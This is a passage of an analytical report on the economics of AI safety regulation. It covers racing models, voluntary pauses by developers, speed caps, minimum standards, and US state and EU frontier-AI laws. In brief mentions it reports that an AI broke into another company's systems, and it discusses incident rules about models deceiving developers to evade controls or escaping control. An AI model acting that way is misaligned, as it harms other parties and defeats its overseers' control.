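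Companies can also respond by buying more computing power, which the developers in Gan's model cannot do because their stock of it grows at a fixed rate. Buying more would weaken the slowdown in the case where customers keep their share.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Two leading developers slowed some of their work in 2026, though no law required it. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns among its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

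On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, by six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and align the model's behaviour more closely with human intentions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

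Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring projects, mainly from the teams that train models and run them for customers. More than 100 others were to follow. The developers Gan describes free up resources for safety by serving fewer customers. Anthropic instead took at least some of its added safety staff from the teams that make its models more capable, which is closer to the case where a safety minimum slows the race.

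Other work continued during the pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that smaller research projects would make up for part of the delay. This is a modest offset within one company. ABC News also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company can lose six weeks and still advance much further in a year than it used to.

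Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches newsletter article, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, and it released new models in September and November. The article still accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

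A short delay fits Gan's model fairly well, even though competition makes its developers race. A racing developer has already chosen a speed at which it would gain roughly as much from another month of safety as it would lose. In the baseline, six weeks of delay would reduce its chance of winning the prize from about 33 to 31 percent. In total, it would lose just under 4 percent of its expected earnings, but the lower risk of catastrophe would be worth almost as much to it. A voluntary delay of several years would be much harder to explain. The year's incidents may also have convinced companies that a month of delay was worth more than they had thought, which would make even a racing developer slow down.

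The effect on the industry depends on what rivals do. Gan calculates that if one of the three developers cut its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two would also slow down, but only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule at the same level would bring. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace development. But each company would gain by breaking an agreement on limits while the others kept it. Gan expects no slowdown from the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House that month, because it covers audits and does not limit speed.

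Anthropic delayed training because it had not reached the level of security and alignment that it had decided it needed first. The standard in Gan's model, a required share of computing power, never makes a developer wait, because the developer can meet it and train a new model on the same day. A standard that must be met before a model is trained or released limits how fast a developer can move as well as how little care it can take, as the quality standard in Qi's model does.

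### Limiting speed directly

A law could also limit speed itself. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a working paper by two MIT economists, examines how a regulator should set such a limit when the company may know more than the regulator. People can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which is risky if they can't reverse the step, or by waiting for more evidence, which delays the benefits. A company that gets a larger share of the gains than of the losses will scale up too early.

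Suppose an AI system has a one in four chance of being unsafe and can't be withdrawn after release. It would bring society a gain of 10 a year if it is safe and a loss of 20 a year if it isn't. Releasing it now has an expected value of 2.5 a year, or 5 over two years. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is safe, society could release it only if it is safe and expect 7.5 from the second year alone, so society should wait. But a company that receives the whole gain and bears only a quarter of the loss expects 12.5 over the two years from releasing now and 7.5 from waiting, so it releases now.

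Koh and Sanguanmoo propose capping how far the company may scale up the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows, and adjusts it as evidence comes in. The company may do as it likes below the cap. In the example, the cap would be zero in the first year, and the regulator would lift it if the evidence showed the system was safe.

A proof shows that no tax or other rule guarantees society a better worst-case result than a cap on scaling up, when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how strongly it favours scaling up. The company may have learned nothing that the regulator doesn't know, and in that case the regulator can't do better than its own preferred path, which is the one the cap allows. If the company knows more and chooses to stay below the cap, its information must be worrying enough to hold back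 even a company that is too eager to scale up, so its caution also benefits society.

A regulator also has to keep to its rule. After a company scales up, the regulator may want to change the tax it announced, and a company that expects this can act to influence the change. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among the rules with the best guarantee, only a cap that changes with the evidence leaves the regulator with no better rule to switch to later. This result also holds when waiting gives people time to make the technology safer, which is the reason for delay in Gan's model.

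The model contains one company and no rivals. The argument that a company's caution is good news for society could fail in a race, where a developer might hold back because it thinks it has already lost. The best worst-case guarantee may differ from the best average result. The regulator also has to measure how far each company has scaled up its technology.

How hard it is to check compliance depends on what the law limits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion preprint (Gan, 2026), lists what a regulator would have to observe under several proposals. For a pause in capability research, the regulator must confirm that no developer is secretly doing any. If developers instead had to use older models for their own research, the regulator would need to know which model the researchers use. In the AI Futures Project's example of this proposal, those models are nine months behind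 the newest. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, Anthropic is trying a much weaker version, waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help build a more powerful one.

The AI Futures Project has also suggested minimum shares of computing power for both safety and customers, 25 and 70 percent in its example, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. A developer could no longer respond to the safety minimum by taking computing power from its customers, so the two minimums together would limit its speed. In the equations of Gan's racing model, developers with these shares would finish after 33 months with a risk of about 12 percent. The regulator would have to recognise which work is really safety research, and even genuine safety research sometimes makes models more capable.

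A ceiling on the risk itself would avoid the need to sort research into categories. Developers that reached the ceiling would have to slow down and do more safety research until they were back under it. Like any outcome standard, a ceiling depends on measuring the risk, and a strict one may take longer to meet than a country is willing to wait. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if developers did no safety research. Even if they used all their computing power for safety, they would need at least 17 months to meet the ceiling. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, developers could not meet the ceiling within the 30 months that a one-year delay allows.

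## Rules that cover only part of the industry or part of the work

Many AI products pass through two companies. A general-purpose developer trains a large model, and a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. A safety rule can apply to either company or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak minimum standard for the specialist alone can make the finished product less safe than no standard would, because the developer, which the rule doesn't bind, responds in a way that offsets the standard's benefit.

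### A weak standard for the specialist

In the simplest version of the model, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The developer raises it to β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety. The developer receives a share δ of this revenue and the specialist receives the rest. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, multiplied by a cost coefficient, c₀ for the developer and c₁ for the specialist. Their profits are:

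Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose revenue is 4 per unit of safety, the companies split it equally, and both cost coefficients are 1. Each company then receives 2 per unit of final safety, whoever adds it. Each adds 1, because any more would cost it more than it brings in. Final safety is 2, and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

Now suppose the law forbids the specialist to sell a product with safety below 1.8, which is less than the 2 the companies reach without the rule. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 1.8 however little safety the developer adds. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to add all 1.8 itself. It receives 3.6 and spends 1.8² = 3.24, so it still makes a profit of 0.36 and stays in business. It has no reason to go beyond 1.8, since without the rule it would have added only 1. The developer receives 3.6 and spends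 nothing, so its profit rises from 3 to 3.6, while final safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

If the developer adds no safety, it earns twice the minimum, which is more than 3 if the minimum is above 1.5. A minimum below 1.5 therefore changes nothing, and one between 1.5 and 2 lowers final safety to the minimum. If the minimum is above 2, a specialist that had to meet it alone would lose money and drop out, leaving the developer with no revenue. The developer therefore has to add enough safety to keep the specialist in business. With a minimum of 3, the developer adds 0.55, the specialist adds 2.45, and final safety rises to 3. The table compares these cases with three rules that also apply to the developer.

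| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 for the specialist | 0.55 | 2.45 | 3 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 1.5 for the developer | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.8 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.35 | 1.91 |
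| 2 for the developer, 4 for the specialist | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that for every revenue split that gives both companies a share, some minimum standard lowers safety. The range of harmful minimums is narrower when the specialist keeps more of the revenue. If it kept 80 percent in this example, only minimums between 1.8 and 2 would lower safety.

Real companies can renegotiate the split after a rule appears. If the two chose the split that maximized their joint profit, the harmful range would shrink to between about 1.76 and 2. Laufer and colleagues also ran almost 50,000 simulated games in which companies invested in performance as well as safety. They found harmful rules under all three bargaining methods they tried.

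A strict standard for one field can also make products in another field less safe. Suppose the developer supplies the same model to a medical specialist and a legal specialist, each on the terms above. The developer now receives 4 for each unit of safety it adds, 2 from each product. Without a rule, it adds 2 units and each specialist adds 1, so both products reach 3.

If the law requires 3.5 only for medical products, the medical specialist will finish at 3.5 whether the developer adds 1 or 2. The developer then gains from adding safety only through the legal product, so it adds 1. The medical product improves from 3 to 3.5, but the legal product falls from 3 to 2. Laufer and colleagues prove their results for a single specialist, but the profit formulas are the same with two.

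These results depend on customers paying for safety. If they pay nothing for it, companies add none without a rule, so a minimum can't make the product less safe. Customers of AI companies can seldom judge safety, so a minimum is less likely to cause a large fall in it.

The specialist must also be able to supply whatever safety the developer leaves out. This is plausible for errors in medical advice, which a specialist can test for and correct, but less so for a model's knowledge of how to build a weapon. If the specialist in the example could add no safety, the developer would add 1 without a rule. A minimum of 1.8 on the specialist would then force the developer to add 1.8 or lose its only customer, so the rule would in effect regulate the developer.

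Competition among developers would also weaken the effect. The specialist earns 3 when the developer adds 1 to the model's safety and only 0.36 when it adds nothing, so it would switch to a developer that offered a safer model. Laufer and colleagues leave such competition to later work.

### Standards for both companies

A minimum that applies only to the developer doesn't have this problem. If the developer has to add 1.5, the specialist still adds 1, and final safety rises to 2.5. Laufer and colleagues find no harmful minimum of this type. But the developer pays for the improvement, and the specialist gets part of the benefit.

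Minimums for both companies can raise both their profits. If the developer must reach 2 and the specialist must reach 4, each adds 2 and earns 8 − 4 = 4, compared with 3 when there is no rule. A promise to add 2 each would not achieve this. Once the developer had added 2, the specialist would earn 5 by adding 1 and only 4 by adding 2, so it would break the promise and leave the developer with a profit of 2. A developer that expects this adds only 1. The rule works as a commitment device, meaning it makes a promise believable by removing the option to break it.

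Laufer and colleagues show that, in the one-attribute model, setting both requirements slightly above what the companies already do always benefits both companies. When the model also includes performance, this can be false if work on performance makes safety work much cheaper, because the market may then already encourage enough work on both.

Binding both companies is not enough if the developer's minimum is too low. With minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1.8 for the specialist, the developer earns 3.35 by adding only 0.5 and 3 by adding 1, so final safety still falls to 1.8. The developer's minimum would have to be at least about 0.78 to prevent this. Even minimums of 2 and 4 give efficient care only if accidents hurt nobody but the two companies and their customers, because the model leaves out harm to everyone else.

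### Which companies the current rules bind

The newest AI laws put most duties on the developers of the largest models, so they avoid the case where a rule on specialists lowers safety. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

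The Act has separate duties, which start later, for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring. A specialist that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on developer duties only if the changes are large. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this generally means that the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a set of disclosure and reporting duties. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Any company that trains one must publish a short report with each release, report critical safety incidents and make no misleading statements about catastrophic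 risk. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of companies under common control, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York and Illinois have copied most of this design. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the same $500 million threshold for most of the Illinois duties.

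Levi and colleagues call the three state laws a growing patchwork, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a national standard in practice, because developers operate their models in all three states. The laws' similarities matter more to a racing company than their differences, since moving from one of these states to another would change little.

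The revenue threshold leaves out a developer that could matter a great deal in a race. A laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a very dangerous model while selling almost nothing. It would have to report incidents, but not publish or follow a safety framework. A company could also drop out of the "large" category the year after it stopped serving customers to free computing power for research, as developers in Gan's model do.

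Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that New York replaced its original definition, based on computing power, with California's revenue threshold. California's legislators deliberately accepted the gap in coverage that this threshold leaves. They wrote in the law that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that such companies might one day pose catastrophic risks that would need further legislation.

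A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Few would hold down their revenue to do this, because the lost sales would cost far more than writing a framework. Splitting into two companies under the same owner wouldn't help either, since the law adds their revenues together. Computing power is easier to adjust. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but its definition doesn't mention computing power used to run a finished model, or to train a larger model whose answers a smaller one learns from. A developer could use computing power in either of these ways to make a capable model with less training that counts toward the threshold.

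There is no established evidence that any developer has stayed below a threshold to escape these duties. Such avoidance would be hard to detect, because the report that California requires with each release doesn't have to state how much computing power the developer used. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies and models the definitions cover.

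### How much care the rules require

The heaviest duty in the state laws is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". California lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models. California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help someone make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escape human control.

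The company decides how much of this risk to accept. Suppose one developer promises to release no model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and another allows 1 in 100. Both can comply with California's law if they describe their method truthfully and keep to it. Neither has to take efficient care, and the second has no legal reason to copy the first. In the terms of the Laufer model, the law requires the developer to choose a minimum but doesn't set its level.

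The New York legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a vague outcome standard. The amended text published by the New York State Senate drops the ban and instead forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives names, addresses, owners and contact details, so a company can meet this condition without making any model safer. New York also charges these developers for running the office that administers the law, which could help the office hire inspectors who understand AI.

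Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises rules on what the auditors may see and what the company must publish about the results. The audit could catch a company that ignores its own framework. But Levi and colleagues describe it as an audit of compliance, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The auditor also has a reason to please the developer, which hires it. In Bova and colleagues' scheme, the government pays the inspectors instead.

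An annual audit may also come too late for some models. Anthropic released new models in September and November 2026, and a company that kept up that pace could release about six between audits.

The European rules come closer to requiring a particular level of care. The AI Act requires only that developers assess and reduce systemic risks. Its Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to help show compliance, goes further. Signatories decide for themselves in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable, and they may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risk to be acceptable. They must explain their reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge it and has the power to fine them. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

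The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much weaker. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Like the state laws, it concerns how a company supervises itself, and it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

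| Rule | Companies bound | Amount of care or procedure | Purely internal use | Limit on speed | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Duty to reduce risk; signatories of the Code set the acceptable level | Mostly outside the Act | None, but signatories must stop if they find the risk unacceptable | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
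| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Procedure | Included | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | Procedure | Included | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 and 2028 | Frontier developers; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Procedure, with an annual audit | Included | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
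| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Procedure | Unclear | None | None |

### Internal use, incidents and speed

A developer can use a model it never releases to build a more powerful one, and in the process the unreleased model might escape the developer's control or damage other companies' systems. A rule that applies only at release would not cover this work, and would give a racing company a reason to delay releasing its best model.

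The European duties depend mainly on whether a company puts a model on the market. An explanatory passage in the AI Act excludes a model that the developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If the company later sells the model, the duties apply, and signatories of the Code must assess its risks during development as well.

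The state laws are stricter here. California's definition of a frontier model depends on training, so the framework duty applies before any release. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state's office must agree to it. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists a similar duty in Illinois. None of these duties requires a company to stop using a model after reporting that its risk is high.

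California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. California and New York require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. But the definition of an incident is narrow. In California, theft of a model or loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk that has come about.

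Developers must report one type of incident even if it injures nobody. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and clearly increases catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers, did modest damage and deceived nobody at its own developer would probably fall outside the definition. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some types of incident to those that cause harm. Developers therefore don't have to report some near misses that regulators could learn from before a serious accident.

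None of these rules regulates how fast companies develop models. A developer in California must publish its report by the time it releases a model, and can write the report while finishing the model. A company that follows every procedure can still train its next model as soon as it has the computing power. A duty to publish a framework uses hardly any computing power, unlike the minimum standard in Gan's model. Such a duty gives developers little reason to speed up, but it also removes little risk unless it changes what they do.

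The Code of Practice could slow a company down because it requires signatories to stop when they find the risk unacceptable. How often they stop will depend on where they set the acceptable level of risk and how readily the AI Office objects. A company that expects to race hard has an interest in setting that level high.

### Penalties and enforcement so far

California can fine a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, not reporting an incident or breaking its own framework. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) sets the maximum at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. An earlier version had allowed $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. New York's amendment also cut its maximum penalties tenfold, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according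 to Morrison Foerster. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports maximums of $1 million and $3 million in Illinois.

These penalties are small for the companies. A company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as large, takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than California's maximum penalty for a violation. If the state caught one violation in four, a penalty of $1 million would deter only violations worth less than $250,000 to the company. A developer that could speed up an important release by skipping tests it had promised would gain much more than that. New York's penalty for operating without a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

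The maximum European fine rises with a company's revenue. At 3 percent, a company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a violation. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which threatens the prize for winning the race. Bova and colleagues' results suggest that this threat deters racing companies much more than the loss of a little income.

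Companies have reasons to comply besides fines. A lawsuit would embarrass a company with customers and investors, and one careless release might involve several violations. California also protects employees who manage the risk of critical incidents when they report serious dangers or breaches of the law to the authorities. Large developers must give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. An employee who knows that the company skipped a test can tell the state, even though no published document would mention it.

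All of these laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and New York can't penalise anyone under the RAISE Act before 2027. In Illinois, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. California's law has applied since January 2026, but outsiders have had little to judge compliance by. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until January 2027.

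### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies wrote safety frameworks that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor behaved worse. Anthropic's old policy had a footnote of this kind, and its current policy contains two promises to delay that depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

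Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant developers took similar precautions, and that its adoption of them might depend on whether others did so.

These clauses are good evidence that the companies expect rivals to affect how much care they take. They are weaker evidence of how companies respond to legal standards, because these versions are older than the three state laws and a company may keep such a clause for years without using it. Such a clause can also be reasonable, because if a rival has already released a model that gives everyone the same dangerous help, restricting access to a second one prevents little further harm.

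Under California's law, the state can fine a company for breaking its published framework, but not for using an exception written into it. A company can also change its framework without the state's approval, though if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Fines for broken promises may encourage companies to promise less. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, but it blamed competition and flaws in the policy's design, so this is not evidence that the fines had that effect.

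Suppose three large developers promise in their frameworks to run the tests from the earlier example, which cost 2 and prevent harm of 10. Each reserves the right to stop if a rival releases a comparable model without running them. A fourth developer, with revenue below $500 million, then releases such a model. The other three may lawfully skip the tests, and society loses 8 for each model they release untested. OpenAI's conditions would forbid it to skip the tests if doing so meaningfully raised the overall risk, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

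## How the height of the minimum and the leader's lead act together

The longer a developer's lead, the more time it can spend on safety and still finish first. If the lead is short, a rival can overtake it by skipping a few precautions. A minimum standard limits how many precautions the rival can skip, so the care a leader can take without losing the race depends on both its lead and the height of the minimum. A simple model of a race shows how the two combine.

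### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each developer has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the higher score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so if the winner chose 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With a lead of 0.2 in capability, the leader can choose a safety level 0.2 higher than its rival's and still tie.

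A developer receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, and nothing if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the developer receives 1 − e. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a developer minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can accept defeat and expect (1 − e)s. It can also cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which gives it about s − Δ. It accepts defeat as long as

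(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 0.5, it chooses 0.4. The laggard then expects 0.2 from losing and would get slightly less than 0.2 from winning. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard would expect 0.25 from losing and almost 0.3 from winning, so it would overtake the leader.

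Armstrong and colleagues report only this level, which is the safest of several stable outcomes. A laggard that will lose has no strong reason to prefer one safety level to another, and the leader can be at most 0.2 safer than the laggard. The leader can therefore choose 0.4 if the laggard settles on 0.2, but has to come down to 0.2 if the laggard takes no care.

Extra competitors usually narrow the lead. Suppose each developer's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is still 0.5. With two developers, the average gap between first and second place is a third, and Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 42 percent probability of disaster. With five, the average gap is a sixth and the probability is 67 percent.

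### Adding a legal minimum

Armstrong and colleagues do not include regulation, but we can extend their model by forbidding both developers to choose a safety level below f. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard has to go below s − Δ. It can't do this legally if s − Δ is no higher than f, so the leader can always afford Δ + f. It can also still afford Δ/e, as before. The leader's safety is therefore

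max(Δ/e, Δ + f), up to a limit of 1.

The table gives the result for three different leads, with an enmity of 0.5.

| Minimum standard | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.05 | With a lead of 0.2 | With a lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |

With a lead of 0.2, a minimum of 0.3 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.5, even though the leader was already above the minimum. The leader takes more care because the minimum forces its rival to take more care. A regulator who looked only at the leader might wrongly conclude that the rule was pointless, because the leader already complied.

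A minimum of 0.1 leaves the leader's safety at 0.4, but it removes the worst outcome because the laggard can no longer settle on zero. The leader therefore never has to go below 0.3. Once the minimum is above 0.2, each increase raises the leader's safety by the same amount, and at 0.8 the leader is completely safe. In this model, precautions only slow a company down, so complete safety is also the efficient level. Real precautions also cost money, so the efficient level would be lower.

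The narrower the leader's lead, the higher the minimum must be to reach a given level of safety. For a safety level of 0.5, the minimum must be 0.3 if the leader is 0.2 ahead and 0.45 if it is 0.05 ahead. A leader that is 0.4 ahead reaches that level without a minimum. Dario Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that leads are short, but nobody knows how much safety a month's lead makes possible.

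A minimum also prevents more disasters when more developers are racing. If we average over all possible leads, a minimum of 0.3 cuts the probability of disaster from 42 to 34 percent with two developers, and from 67 to 52 percent with five.

Developers could also take more care if they minded losing less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a pledge by every company to give away part of its winnings. Suppose each company pledges half and values a donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar it keeps. Effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to 0.31, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.64. A minimum would have to be 0.44 to have the same effect. The pledge requires no inspection of safety work, but a company that wins an enormous prize might refuse to pay.

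### When the rule slows one developer more

Complying with a rule seldom burdens two companies equally. If compliance slows the laggard by 0.1 more than the leader, perhaps because the laggard has fewer people to do the paperwork, the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. This happens even if the minimum is zero and the paperwork makes no model safer. A rule that burdens the laggard more can therefore reduce the risk of disaster, though a large company may want such a rule simply because it is profitable. If compliance instead slows the leader by 0.1 more, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the leader's safety falls to 0.2.

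Exempting the laggard can be worse for safety than having no rule. A law with a revenue threshold, like California's, could exempt a laggard that has large investors but few sales. Suppose the leader must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard has no minimum. The laggard can win with a level just under 0.3, and winning at that level is worth more to it than the 0.25 it expects from losing. The leader can't respond because it can't legally go below 0.5. Safety falls from 0.4 with no rule to about 0.3, whereas applying the same minimum to both developers would have raised it to 0.7.

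Any minimum between 0.4 and 0.6 that covers only the leader reduces safety in this example. Above 0.6, the laggard still wins, but the rule holds the leader back so much that the laggard can take more care than the leader took without a rule.

### Cheating, unknown leads and other ways to go faster

The leader can rely on the minimum only if the laggard obeys it. A higher minimum makes the leader safer but also gives the laggard more to gain by cheating. With a minimum of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the laggard secretly goes just below 0.3, it wins the race and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 70 percent, but its expected payoff rises only from 0.25 to 0.3. With a minimum of 0.8, the leader chooses 1, and cheating can raise the laggard's expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8.

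If the regulator catches one cheat in four, the fine in that last case has to exceed 1.2, which is more than the prize for winning. Barring the cheat from releasing its model would prevent the harm whenever the regulator caught it in time, but would not deter the laggard much, because it was going to lose anyway.

If the leader suspects that its rival might cheat, that can undo the effect of the minimum even when the rival complies. A leader that believes its rival could hide a shortfall of 0.1 will treat a minimum of 0.3 as if it were 0.2, and go back to a safety level of 0.4.

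The formula also assumes that both developers know the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues examine the case where each knows only its own capability. With two developers, each chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), where c is its capability and e is the enmity between them, so a developer with a capability of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses 0.4. If we add a minimum of 0.3 and solve the same equations, it chooses 0.5. The safety level of a developer with a capability of 0.9 rises less, from 0.6 to 0.68. The minimum directly binds only weak developers. It affects stronger ones because each developer responds to slightly weaker ones, and this effect shrinks as capability rises.

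In another version, developers don't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because companies know what resources they have but not how hard the AI will be to build. All developers then choose the same safety level, and a minimum changes nothing unless it is higher than that level. If capabilities range from 0 to 0.6, for example, developers choose a safety level of 0.6, so a minimum of 0.3 has no effect.

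If luck affects who wins, a leader also can't be sure of finishing first after spending its whole lead on safety. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between two countries, greater capability raises the probability of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

The leader must also want to use its lead to take more care. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it has no other use for its lead, because winning by a large margin is worth no more than winning by a small one. A real company might use the time to launch products or widen its lead. If it used the whole lead that way, it would take no more care than the laggard, and a minimum of 0.3 would give a safety level of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Anthropic's promise to delay when no competitor is close behind commits it to using a lead to take more care.

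Finally, developers in this model can go faster only by cutting the safety that the law measures. Real developers have other ways, such as taking computing power from customers, as in Gan's model, or skipping checks that the law doesn't cover. Suppose both developers skip such checks, each gaining 0.1 in speed and losing 0.1 in real safety. The lead is still 0.2. With a minimum of 0.3, an inspector would record the leader's safety as 0.5, but the true level would be 0.4, the same as without the rule.

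### An experiment on falling behind

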